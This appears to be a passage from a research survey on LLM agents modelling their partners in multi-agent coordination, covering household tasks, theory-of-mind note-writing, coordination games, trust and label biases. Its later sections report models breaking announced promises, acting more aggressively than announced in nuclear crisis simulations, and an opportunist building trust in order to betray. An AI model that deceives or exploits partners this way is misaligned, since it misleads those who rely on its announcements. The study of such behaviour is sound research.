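Testing the third premise requires an experiment that compares an explicit step with other ways of helping the agent. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* reports one of the largest such experiments. A simulated human and a robot worked together on 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. Separate copies of the same language model planned for each, and the two couldn't message each other. Both could move objects, but only the human could clean, fill, pour, or switch things on and off.

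The researchers turned three features on and off independently, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations:

- **Seeing the partner's state.** When both were in the same room, each could see what the other was doing, such as "picking up an apple", as well as the objects the other could see.
- **Sharing object knowledge.** When both were in the same room, they automatically pooled what they knew about where objects were and what state they were in, with no record of who had found what.
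- **Predicting the next action.** At each planning step, the model had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

They ran all eight combinations with each of four models. The table shows results without prediction. Each cell gives the percentage of actions that moved objects unnecessarily, then the average number of simulation steps per task.

| Information available | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
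|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.3% / 4,214 | 39.4% / 3,056 | 44.3% / 4,118 | 38.2% / 3,857 |
| Partner's state | 58.5% / 4,022 | 36.5% / 3,425 | 33.0% / 3,193 | 28.1% / 3,112 |
| Object knowledge | 69.6% / 4,914 | 43.0% / 3,041 | 38.2% / 3,081 | 34.8% / 2,951 |
| Both | 58.5% / 3,781 | 36.5% / 3,095 | 33.3% / 2,911 | 27.5% / 2,794 |

Seeing the partner's state reduced wasted effort for all four models. Sharing object knowledge cut the number of steps by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek, and barely changed how many tasks they completed. But it made Llama 8B, the weakest model, take more steps and complete fewer tasks. The researchers suggest that, without information about what its partner was doing, Llama couldn't tell why objects had appeared or moved. It took fewer steps with both kinds of information than with neither.

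Prediction had a different effect. The next table gives the percentage of tasks that each pair completed, first without prediction and then with it.

| Information available | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.9 / 55.0 | 76.0 / 72.9 | 80.4 / 76.0 | 82.3 / 75.2 |
| Partner's state | 58.8 / 56.6 | 76.2 / 72.5 | 81.2 / 79.1 | 83.6 / 78.4 |
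| Object knowledge | 54.3 / 56.2 | 76.9 / 72.1 | 79.9 / 75.8 | 82.2 / 75.6 |
| Both | 62.3 / 57.2 | 77.5 / 72.8 | 81.1 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 80.0 |

Success fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The average drop across all 16 was about four percentage points. The researchers ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

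The predictions were often wrong. Even with both kinds of information, no model predicted the right type of action much more than 55% of the time, and that figure counts predictions of what the partner was already doing as correct. When only the partner's next action counted, the best result was about 35%. An agent that wrongly expects its partner to fetch a cup may leave the cup where it is, so the two stay out of each other's way but neither fetches it. This would explain why wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons although success also fell.

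Other differences between the prompts may have contributed. The prediction prompts were longer and listed the partner's possible actions. The models could also write at most 250 tokens at each planning step, and with prediction on, those tokens had to cover their reasoning about both agents, the prediction and their own action. If they came close to the limit, reasoning about the partner left less room for reasoning about the task.

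### Why predicting an action is not inferring a trait

A prediction of the partner's next action is useful only if details such as the object and destination are right. A trait estimate describes what the partner usually does, which is easier to predict than a single act and is enough for decisions such as whether to check its work.

The agents in the household experiment also had little to learn about their individual partners. Both ran on the same model, and each task was separate, so neither could build up a profile of the other over repeated work. The main lasting difference between them was that only the human could perform certain actions, and the prediction prompt already stated this. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a profile of a careless or unhelpful partner would be useless.

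Two of its lessons probably do carry over. First, telling an agent to think about its partner can use up attention without improving decisions. With prediction on, the agents mentioned their partner in 55–100% of planning steps, up from 10–53%, but completed fewer tasks. Second, acting on an unreliable estimate can be worse than having none. A wrong trait estimate might even do more harm than a wrong prediction, because the agent replaces the prediction at its next planning step but may keep the trait estimate for the whole task.

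### Writing down what the partner thinks

The results for an explicit modelling step are better in conversation. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses Sotopia, a set of simulated social situations. In one example, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. Each agent knows only its own goal, and another language model scores the conversation afterwards.

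The simplest version of the method asks the agent to write notes before each reply about what it and its partner believe, want, intend, feel or know. Hwang and colleagues also trained agents to write better notes and replies:

1. From the opening of a conversation, the model wrote two sets of notes and two possible replies for each set.
2. The researchers simulated up to four more turns after each reply.
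3. Another model scored how well both speakers had achieved their goals.
4. The researchers trained the agent on the notes and replies that led to the highest scores.

To separate the effects, they also trained some agents only on the notes and others only on the replies. The table gives scores out of 10 for achieving goals in the 14 hardest situations, with both speakers using the same version.

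| Version | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Prompted to write notes | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
| Trained on replies only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on notes only | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 |
| Trained on both | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

Prompting agents to write notes, without training them, raised scores by 0.3 to 0.6 points, about as much as training on replies did. Agents trained on both notes and replies scored 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than those trained only on replies, so the notes helped beyond practice at replying. Across all 90 situations, which include many easier ones, the prompt barely changed the Qwen 7B model's score (7.26 without notes and 7.30 with them).

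The notes may have worked partly as a planning aid. The researchers kept them when the conversations that followed went well, without checking that they described the partner correctly. The ordinary model often failed by repeating the same argument, and an instruction not to repeat itself might have reduced this. The experiment did not test agents that wrote equally long notes about something other than mental states.

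The trained agents also benefited from being paired with each other. In the hard situations, their goal scores were higher than those of untrained agents that wrote notes, by 0.61 points for the 3B model and 0.46 for the 7B model. When their partners were ordinary models, the average score of the two speakers usually still rose, but never by more than 0.29. The trained 3B agent achieved its own goal better than the untrained one with only two of the four partners.

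The computation used to model a partner could instead go to extra reasoning about the task, but in some settings that makes agents less cooperative. Li and Shirado (2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in six economic games and found that the reasoning models cooperated less and were less inclined to enforce norms. Groups with more reasoning models earned less over repeated games. A longer chain of thought is therefore not a neutral baseline in games that reward selfishness, because an explicit partner model might look good only because it directs the reasoning towards another agent.

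### Thinking about partners that an agent cannot see

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested a prompt telling agents to consider the other agents when they could observe almost nothing about them. Ten agents each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't see one another's guesses or know how many agents were playing.

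If all ten agents follow the same rule, the total is always a multiple of ten. With a target of 87, the total can alternate between 80 and 90 forever unless some agents start behaving differently. Riedl compared plain instructions, instructions that also gave each agent a persona (such as a quantum computing engineer), and personas plus a prompt to think about what the others might guess and adjust accordingly. Each condition had 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents.

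Agents prompted to think about others differed from one another more consistently. The current guesses of any three agents also helped predict the group's next error, which was not true in the other two conditions. Success rates did not differ significantly between conditions. Riedl estimated that the prompt indirectly raised success by 3.4 percentage points by making the guesses more complementary, but the uncertainty range extended to zero.

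He also tried four other models. The table shows the percentage of groups that reached the target.

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Adding the prompt to personas lowered the success rate for three of the four models. With about 100 groups per condition, the individual drops could be due to chance or close to it. Personas alone did better than plain instructions with every model, perhaps because they gave the agents different starting points without requiring them to guess what others were thinking.

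Qwen3 agents often recognised that the group was going back and forth and tried to work out what the others were doing. They had no way to find out, so some kept reasoning without ever settling on a guess. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered more than once.

### When an explicit step helps

Part of the difference between these results comes from what an agent can see and when. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players choose at the same moment, so an agent can see its partner's past moves but not the next one. Coordinating then requires prediction, and the past moves provide a good basis for it. The same is true of Rock-Paper-Scissors, where written hypotheses helped the Hypothetical Minds agent most. In a household task, an agent can often look at what its partner is doing and choose something else. In Riedl's game, an agent can't see any individual's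 past or present behaviour.

Seeing more of the partner also made prediction less harmful in the household tasks, at least for some models. As DeepSeek's agents gained information, its robot predicted the type of action correctly 28%, 37%, 44% and then 49% of the time, while the loss in success shrank from 7.1 to 6.6, 5.2 and 2.4 percentage points. When the Llama models had complete knowledge of the objects in the house, prediction lowered the 70B model's success by only 1.6 points, or 0.6 if it could also see its partner's state. The 8B model's success still fell by 6.2 and 2.3 points in the same two conditions. BayesBeliefAgent avoids some of this loss because ordinary code, rather than the language model, estimates what its partner is doing.

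A longer interaction gives an agent more evidence and more chances to use it. GPT-4 needed four rounds to learn to predict the turn-taking program, so its prediction step would not have helped in a three-round game. In the Sotopia conversations, the ordinary model's goal scores fell as Hwang and colleagues raised the limit from 5 to 20 turns. Agents only prompted to write notes improved slightly but declined after 15 turns, while the trained agents kept improving. But long interactions don't always require a profile, since the networks that Weis and colleagues trained adapted over 100 rounds without one.

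A weak model may be unable to use extra information about its partner, as with Llama 8B and shared object knowledge, while a strong model may already take its partner into account. Without any instruction to predict, the robot mentioned its partner in 10% of planning steps with Llama 8B, 13% with Llama 70B, 30% with Gemini and 39% with DeepSeek. The models' success rates followed the same order. In Werewolf, OpenAI's o3 won almost every game without profiles, so adding them could do little to improve its win rate.

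An explicit step should therefore help most when a model can recognise what its partner is doing but doesn't act on it, as GPT-4 did with the turn-taking program. Later models differ widely in how well they handle that game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of repeated Battle of the Sexes games, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and the very large Llama 3.1 405B remained mostly uncoordinated. These averages include games in which the models had some information about the other player's personality, so they don't measure implicit adaptation alone. Newer models can still benefit from an explicit step. GPT-5-nano's goal score in the hard Sotopia situations rose from 6.24 to 6.67 when it wrote notes, a gain similar to those of the much older Qwen and Llama models.

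## How partner models cause miscoordination

Two agents with the same goal can reason carefully about each other and clash as a result. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road may both swerve to the same side, each trying to make room for the other.

### Two agents that wait for each other

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this problem in a simple game. Two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds without talking. In each round, both get 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so each agent can score at most 75. An agent sees only its partner's previous choice, and every game starts as if both had just chosen the same option.

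The researchers built agents with three orders of theory of mind. Suppose both agents have just chosen A:

- An order-0 agent ignores its partner's reasoning. It sees that the partner chose A, so it switches to B.
- An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is order 0. It expects the partner to switch to B, so it stays with A.
- An order-2 agent assumes that its partner is order 1. It expects the partner to stay with A, so it switches to B.

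Two order-1 agents therefore both stay with A, each waiting for the other to change, and score 0. Two order-0 agents also score 0, because they both switch to B and then both switch back. But when an order-0 agent meets an order-1 agent, only the order-0 agent switches. Their choices then differ, so neither has a reason to change again, and they score 75.

Mu and colleagues got exactly these scores from agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. They also tested the agents in two grids, where each agent had to reach its own target without blocking the other, and in a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen. The table shows the average score in the game and the average number of steps in the other tasks, which were limited to 30 steps in the grids and 100 in the kitchen.

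| Orders of the two agents | Game (points) | Wide grid (steps) | Narrow grid (steps) | Overcooked (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 48.9 |

Agents worked well together when their orders of reasoning differed by exactly one. In the two-choice game, a pair succeeds whenever one agent's rule is to switch and the other's is to stay, and orders 0 and 2 behave identically. The result therefore doesn't mean that deeper reasoning is better or worse in itself.

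### Estimating the partner's order

Mu and colleagues also built an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's order as they play. It keeps three imaginary partners, one of each order, and predicts what each would do next. It bases its choice on one of these predictions, and afterwards records an error for every imaginary partner whose move it predicted differently from the real partner's.

The researchers tested two ways of choosing the prediction. Follow-the-Leader always uses the imaginary partner with the fewest errors. Hedge picks one at random but favours those with fewer errors, because each error cuts an imaginary partner's weight by 63%. With partners of a fixed order, both versions scored between 70 and 75. When the adaptive agent met a copy of itself, Follow-the-Leader scored 0 and Hedge averaged 68.

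The reason for the 0 becomes clear if we follow two Follow-the-Leader agents that have both just chosen A and settle ties in favour of order 0:

| Round | Each assumes its partner is | So it expects the partner to | And chooses | But the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 0 | Switch to B | A | Stays with A |
| 2 | Order 1 | Stay with A | B | Switches to B |
| 3 | Order 0 | Switch to A | B | Stays with B |
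| 4 | Order 1 | Stay with B | A | Switches to A |

Each agent treats its partner as fixed when the partner is learning too, as in the theorems on mutual learning. Both revise their estimates of each other in the same way at the same time, so each estimate fits the round that just ended but not the next.

With Hedge, two copies can draw different imaginary partners. In the first round, each copy stays with probability 2/3 and switches with probability 1/3, so their choices differ with probability 4/9. Once their choices differ, all three imaginary partners make the same prediction, and the pair stays coordinated. An average of 68 means the agents lost fewer than one and a half rounds.

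The random draws matter more here than the estimates of the partner's order. An agent that tossed a coin each round until its choice differed from its partner's, and then kept that choice, would lose one round on average and score about 70. This holds whether its partner is a copy of itself or an agent of any fixed order. Estimating the partner's order therefore adds at most 5 points in this game.

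Estimating a partner's theory-of-mind order might help more in Overcooked, where two cooks can clash in many ways. When Mu and colleagues paired different kinds of agent, those that adapted to their partner's order averaged 48 or 49 steps, compared with 56 to 65 for fixed-order agents. But a standard reinforcement learning agent, which doesn't estimate its partner's order, also averaged 49.

Agents that can talk have another way to break the tie, since one could announce that it will take A. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one-sentence messages before play on four small open-weight models in repeated two-action games. The messages cut the average rate at which agents changed their action between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. That would stop two order-0 agents from switching back and forth together. However, steadier play is not always better coordinated,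 because two order-1 agents never switch and still score nothing.

### When depth matters less

Mu and colleagues then added a third option, C, to their game, so that two of the three choices would differ from the partner's. They also raised the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0.1 to 0.9.

Pairs that had always failed now scored between 41 and 66. Most pairs whose orders differed by one did worse than before, with scores between 47 and 74. Two agents choosing at random would choose differently two thirds of the time and score 50, so the order-1 and order-2 pair, at 47, gained nothing from having suitable orders. Because the options and the temperature changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

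Mismatched reasoning depth is therefore most harmful when only one action fits the partner's and both agents follow their reasoning strictly. Two agents in a narrow passage are closer to these conditions than a software team, where an agent usually has several useful things to do.

### Profiles that outlast the behaviour

A partner model that has long been accurate can also cause miscoordination if the partner then changes. Abdurahman and colleagues tested this with their written trait profiles by changing one of the scripted partner's traits after 25 of the 50 rounds. For example, a cooperative partner might become uncooperative, or a competent one might start to fail. The table compares the F1 scores for judging the new traits with those from games without a change.

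| Game and trait | No profile, after change | With profile, after change | With profile, no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, competence | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, warmth | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Stag Hunt, competence | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Stag Hunt, warmth | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Agents with profiles judged their partners much less accurately after the partners' behaviour changed. When a cooperative partner turned uncooperative, they often kept proposing to hunt stag for several rounds and cited the earlier rounds as their reason. In the Stag Hunt, they chose the best action less often than agents without profiles. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they still did better than agents without profiles, though worse than with a partner whose behaviour stayed the same.

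Part of this difference may come from the games. Since a partner's warmth never changed the best reply in this Prisoner's Dilemma, an outdated view of that warmth did not harm the agent. In the Stag Hunt, an agent should switch to hare as soon as a competent partner stops cooperating.

The profile prompt called for dominant patterns, which can take a long time to change. Suppose a partner cooperates in 85% of the first 25 rounds and 15% of the rounds after that. Its overall cooperation rate stays above 50% for roughly another 25 rounds, which is the rest of the game.

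### Noticing that a partner has changed

Abdurahman and colleagues suggest giving recent events more weight, looking only at the most recent rounds, or prompting the agent to check for changes. They did not test any of these.

An agent that used a simple count of only the last five rounds would usually notice the change within four rounds, and would misjudge a steady partner only 3% of the time. The window works this well because the two kinds of partner behave so differently. If one cooperated 60% of the time and the other 40%, a five-round window would be wrong 32% of the time and a 25-round window 15%. A short window suits partners that change often and differ clearly, while a long one suits steady partners that are hard to tell apart. This is also why a cautious written profile helped in Abdurahman and colleagues' noisy games.

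Another approach is to keep the agent from ever becoming too certain about its partner. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that does this with a fixed-share algorithm. The agent clusters the strategies it met in training, scores each cluster by how well it predicts the partner, and allows for the partner switching clusters.

The warm and cold types from earlier, which cooperate with probability 0.85 and 0.15, illustrate the effect. After 25 cooperative moves in a row, ordinary Bayesian updating needs 25 defections to bring the two types back to even odds. If the agent instead redistributes 5% of its total probability equally between the types after every round, "cold" never falls below about 3%, and two defections in a row are enough to make it the more likely type. However, the agent will occasionally mistake a warm partner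 for a cold one, because a warm partner defects twice in any given pair of rounds about 2% of the time.

An agent can also try to detect directly when its partner changes type. Mirsky and colleagues describe ConvCPD, which turns the likelihoods of the different types over time into an image-like form and uses a neural network to find when the partner switched. This helps when the partner changes to a type that the agent had almost ruled out. BayesBeliefAgent's contradiction test similarly detects changes in what a partner is currently doing.

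Faster adaptation doesn't always improve cooperation. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), ten people played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that switched strategy. The people adapted more slowly than the best AI model and earned less at first, but cooperated more in the long run. A sample of ten is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that an agent that reacts to every defection may give up on partners too soon.

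### Writing off a good partner

Suppose an agent delegates jobs to a partner only while the partner's successes at least equal its failures, and the partner succeeds at 80% of jobs. If the partner fails the first job, the agent stops delegating and never sees another result. This could also happen later, if the partner starts well but its failures come to outnumber its successes.

Let *x* be the probability that the partner's failures ever outnumber its successes. This happens if the first job fails, or if the first job succeeds and the record then drops by one twice. Each of those drops also has probability *x*, so:

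*x* = 0.2 + 0.8*x*²

The solutions are 1 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The first can't be right, because a partner that usually succeeds tends to build up a lead. The agent therefore has a 25% chance of permanently dropping this good partner, and 23 of those 25 percentage points come from the first three jobs.

An agent that underrates a partner stops delegating to it, so the agent would never see the evidence that its opinion is wrong. Unfairly low opinions last longer than unfairly high ones, because an agent that overrates a partner keeps delegating and sees the failures.

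If the agent keeps a partner whose failures outnumber its successes by one, the chance of dropping the good partner falls to 0.25², or about 6%. But a bad partner that succeeds 20% of the time would then get 1.7 more jobs on average and fail 1.3 of them.

An agent can also respond to a failure by checking the partner's work more often. This avoids the trap, because every check provides new evidence. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) studied this response in a game where four agents each know one part of a password. Three run on the tested model, and the fourth is a script. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part or submit the whole password. A wrong password eliminates the agent that submits it, but if nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random.

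The table shows the average number of checks per game. In the last column, the scripted teammate made a mistake in the first game and none in the next ten. The figures in that column cover only those ten games.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
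| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Four of the models learned to check a reliable teammate much less. After a teammate made a single early mistake, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked it about as often as if Gemini had no memory, despite the teammate's ten correct games. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at the teammate that had failed. Claude Opus also increased its checks on teammates that had never made a mistake. Chen says Claude Sonnet did the same, but its total number of checks didn't rise after the mistake, so it showed little extra suspicion.

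The agents also checked a teammate more when its mistakes came close together. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate when it failed twice in a row, compared with 24% when the two failures were four games apart. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that the agents keep a brief account of each teammate from game to game, and that two failures in a row fit an account of the teammate as "unreliable" better than two scattered ones do. Each condition had only ten runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

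Constant checking also causes failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most, and its agents survived only 44% of the time in games with an imperfect teammate, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Of its agents' deaths, 99% happened because nobody had submitted a password, not because the agents had trusted a wrong answer.

### Names and labels

A small initial bias can make an agent much more likely to drop good partners unfairly. Suppose the agent credits every partner from its own model family with one imaginary success. Among partners that succeed 80% of the time, it will then drop 6% of those from its own family but 25% of outsiders. Its records will seem to justify this, because every outsider it dropped had failed more often than it had succeeded.

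Agents do show biases of this kind. *Agents-as-Peers* reports effects of names and answer order, and *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) reports a small name bias over 14,000 games of Mini-Mafia, a hidden-role game. Players called Bob won 56.0% of their games and players called Diana won 53.8%, apparently because the models trusted some names more than others.

Group labels have larger effects. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.7% when the others were labelled as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another. The groups could be model families, humans and AIs, or simply "Blue" and "Green".

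For model families alone, the rise for the model's own family was not statistically significant, but the fall for other families was. Giving outsiders less weight helped here because they were always wrong. It would presumably do harm if outsiders agreed on the right answer, but the experiment didn't test that. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, most of the group effects became too small to detect.

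*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on teamwork. Groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families had to elect a leader or agree on whom to remove. Each agent could message two others per round, and agents gained nothing by favouring their own family.

When the agents could see labels showing each other's model family, they split into factions by family. In the strictly cooperative tasks, they needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours, and disappeared when the agents saw no labels. The models' preference for their own family's writing style was too weak to produce factions by itself.

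Using a label can be reasonable in a leader election with no right answer, because agents need some way to single out a candidate and a label is one of the few differences they can see. But agents also used labels when groups answered difficult science questions, and labelled groups were about 10% less likely to be right.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents and showing them only to the system that assigns the work. But a model's family name can help an agent make a first guess about an unfamiliar partner's habits. A description of the relevant habit, such as "often leaves its assumptions unstated", would keep some of that information without giving the agents a group to identify with.

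### Giving a partner another chance

Hiding labels removes one source of unfair judgements, but the agent in the write-off example had no bias and still dropped a quarter of its good partners. To correct such mistakes, it has to occasionally give dropped partners a new job.

Suppose delegating a job saves 10 minutes if the partner succeeds and wastes 20 if it fails. A partner that succeeds 80% of the time saves 4 minutes per job on average, while one that succeeds 20% of the time wastes 14. If both kinds are equally common, the agent eventually drops all the bad partners and a quarter of the good ones, so one in five dropped partners is good.

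The agent now gives a dropped partner one more job. If the partner succeeds, the agent returns to its old rule, and if it fails, the agent drops it permanently. The chance that the partner is good, passes this test and is never dropped again is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 12%. This saves an average of about half a minute per remaining job. The retrial and the jobs that go to bad partners that pass it add about 14 minutes in total, so retrying saves time overall if about 30 or more jobs remain.

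The agent can test its partner on a job where failure does little damage, as long as the job still tests what the agent needs to know. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, a software change affects how a partner performs on only one kind of job, so the agent can't learn about the change from the partner's results on another kind.

Current models differ greatly in whether they will accept a slightly higher immediate cost to learn about a partner. In 15 of Chu and Huang's scenarios, the best first choice had a slightly higher immediate cost but provided information that reduced later costs by more. In one, an agent could rely on a single adviser's route, at an expected cost of 1.860, or reserve two advisers' routes, at 1.837. Reserving both would not show which adviser had been right, and it raised the expected total over three rounds from 8.681 to 9.282. GPT-5.6 Sol made the better long-term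 choice in all 15 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 12, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none.

In seven of these scenarios, Sonnet always took the immediate saving, but in matching versions that offered the information as a separate audit, it bought the audit every time. This suggests it was not generally reluctant to pay for information, and a harness could help such a model by presenting a retrial as an explicit test. However, the model might then buy even more tests it doesn't need. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a trial of a partner, although the trial reduced their expected losses by only 0.046.

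## Exploiting and faking traits

An accurate trait estimate helps an agent find a loyal and capable partner, whether it plans to cooperate with that partner or cheat it. A partner that knows how the agent uses the estimate can try to manipulate the estimate.

### Exploiting a loyal partner

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Abdurahman and colleagues used, the best reply to a competent partner is to testify against it, even if it is loyal. The agent gains half a point and the partner loses at least 9.5. A quarter of the scripted partners were both cooperative and competent. The "payoff-optimal" decision with these partners was to betray them, so better decisions meant more successful exploitation. In the Stag Hunt, the best reply to such a partner is to hunt stag, which benefits both players.

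The scripts never retaliated. Suppose instead that a competent partner plays Trigger and never forgives a betrayal. If the agent stays silent, it loses 0.5 per round. If it testifies, it loses nothing in the first round and 2 in each round after that, so silence is better if the chance of another round is above 25%. Reciprocity protects this partner. An agent that can tell which partners retaliate will cooperate with them and exploit those that are always kind.

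A shared reward would also change the best reply. An agent that valued its partner's points even a nineteenth as much as its own would stay silent, because it would give up 0.5 points to save its partner 9.5. An agent that had made a binding promise to stay silent would also do so if breaking the promise carried a penalty of more than half a point.

### Promises and trust scores

Promises that nobody enforces are much less reliable. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent planned privately, announced what it would do, chose its action and then rated the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Its next prompt included those ratings.

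One game was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. A single Llama 4 Maverick agent among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 points, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it averaged 0.02, while the others averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, and the others then ordered the expensive one. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else's promises.

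The gap appeared in the first round, before any agent had rated another, so the other models profited from Llama's trust without having to infer it. Nine more rounds with trust ratings did not close the gap. It was large only in this game, where each diner's restraint directly saves the others money.

The ratings measured honesty rather than goodwill. When Claude and GPT agents played together, they ordered the expensive dish in every round. At first they announced the cheap one, but by the fourth round they announced their real orders, and trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 although nobody had become more cooperative. A group of five Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, breaking 98.4% of their promises while earning almost the full 3 points each. An agent that treated broken promises as a sign of low warmth would misjudge both groups.

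Promise-breaking was not a stable trait either. Claude broke none of its promises in one game and 61.9% in another. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study, found that most of the models it tested broke promises without showing in their written reasoning that they recognised this, so a partner that sounds sincere may still break its promises.

### Building trust in order to betray it

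A partner that can predict how an agent will react to a trait has a reason to display that trait. Suppose an agent gives a new partner small jobs, and trusts it with a large one once the agent is more than 95% sure that the partner is warm. Doing a small job properly takes the partner 1 point of effort, and cheating on the large job would gain it 50 points.

With the warm and cold types from earlier, which behave well 85% and 15% of the time, two honest jobs are enough to pass that threshold. An opportunist can therefore give up 2 points to take 50. If ten honest jobs were required, it would still come out 40 points ahead.

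The agent's mistake is to assume that a partner behaves the same way whatever is at stake. Suppose it adds a third type, an opportunist that always does small jobs honestly and always cheats on large ones, and gives this type a starting probability of 10%:

| Honest small jobs so far | Warm | Cold | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 2% | 23% |
| 5 | 67% | Under 0.1% | 33% |
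| 10 | 47% | Under 0.1% | 53% |

Small jobs soon rule out a cold partner, but a perfect record makes the opportunist more likely, because a warm partner occasionally slips and the opportunist never does. If warm partners never slipped, the probability of "warm" would stay at 82% however many small jobs the partner completed. The agent can't settle whether its partner is warm by watching it complete more small jobs.

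In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as rival states in simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model announced an action and then privately chose one, which could be different. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when stakes were low, but once a crisis reached nuclear levels, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

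For most of one game, GPT-5.2 announced more escalation than it carried out. On turn 18, for example, it announced an escalation of 350 on a scale up to 1,000 and carried out one of 80. On turn 19 it both announced and chose a major nuclear campaign. A random accident in the simulation then turned the strike into all-out nuclear war. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini.

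Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation, but the restraint may have been real. GPT-5.2 was also passive in games without a deadline, and lost all of them, so it may have consistently held back until time was about to run out. The models' descriptions of each other were mostly accurate, but they led to bad forecasts because the situation had changed. A rival that relied on GPT-5.2's record would have lost whether the restraint was real or faked, though 21 games are too few to show how often this would happen.

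ETI's profile prompt includes messages as well as actions, so a partner can influence its own ratings by what it says. Written profiles are also slow to reflect a change in behaviour, which would give a betrayer time to profit.

### Steering a partner's learning

An agent can also change its partner's traits. Suppose an agent shares useful information only after its partner has shared some. A partner that learns from experience will start to share more. Researchers call it shaping when one agent acts to steer what another learns.

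Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built shaping into a training method called LOLA. Each agent's strategy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, *θ*₁ for the agent and *θ*₂ for its partner. An ordinary learner adjusts *θ*₁ to raise its expected reward *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂), as if the partner's strategy were fixed. A LOLA agent instead raises

*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂), where Δ*θ*₂ = *η* ∂*V*₂(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)/∂*θ*₂.

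Δ*θ*₂ is the change the partner is about to make to increase its own reward *V*₂, and *η* is the size of that step. This change depends on *θ*₁, so the agent can choose behaviour that makes cooperation rewarding for its partner.

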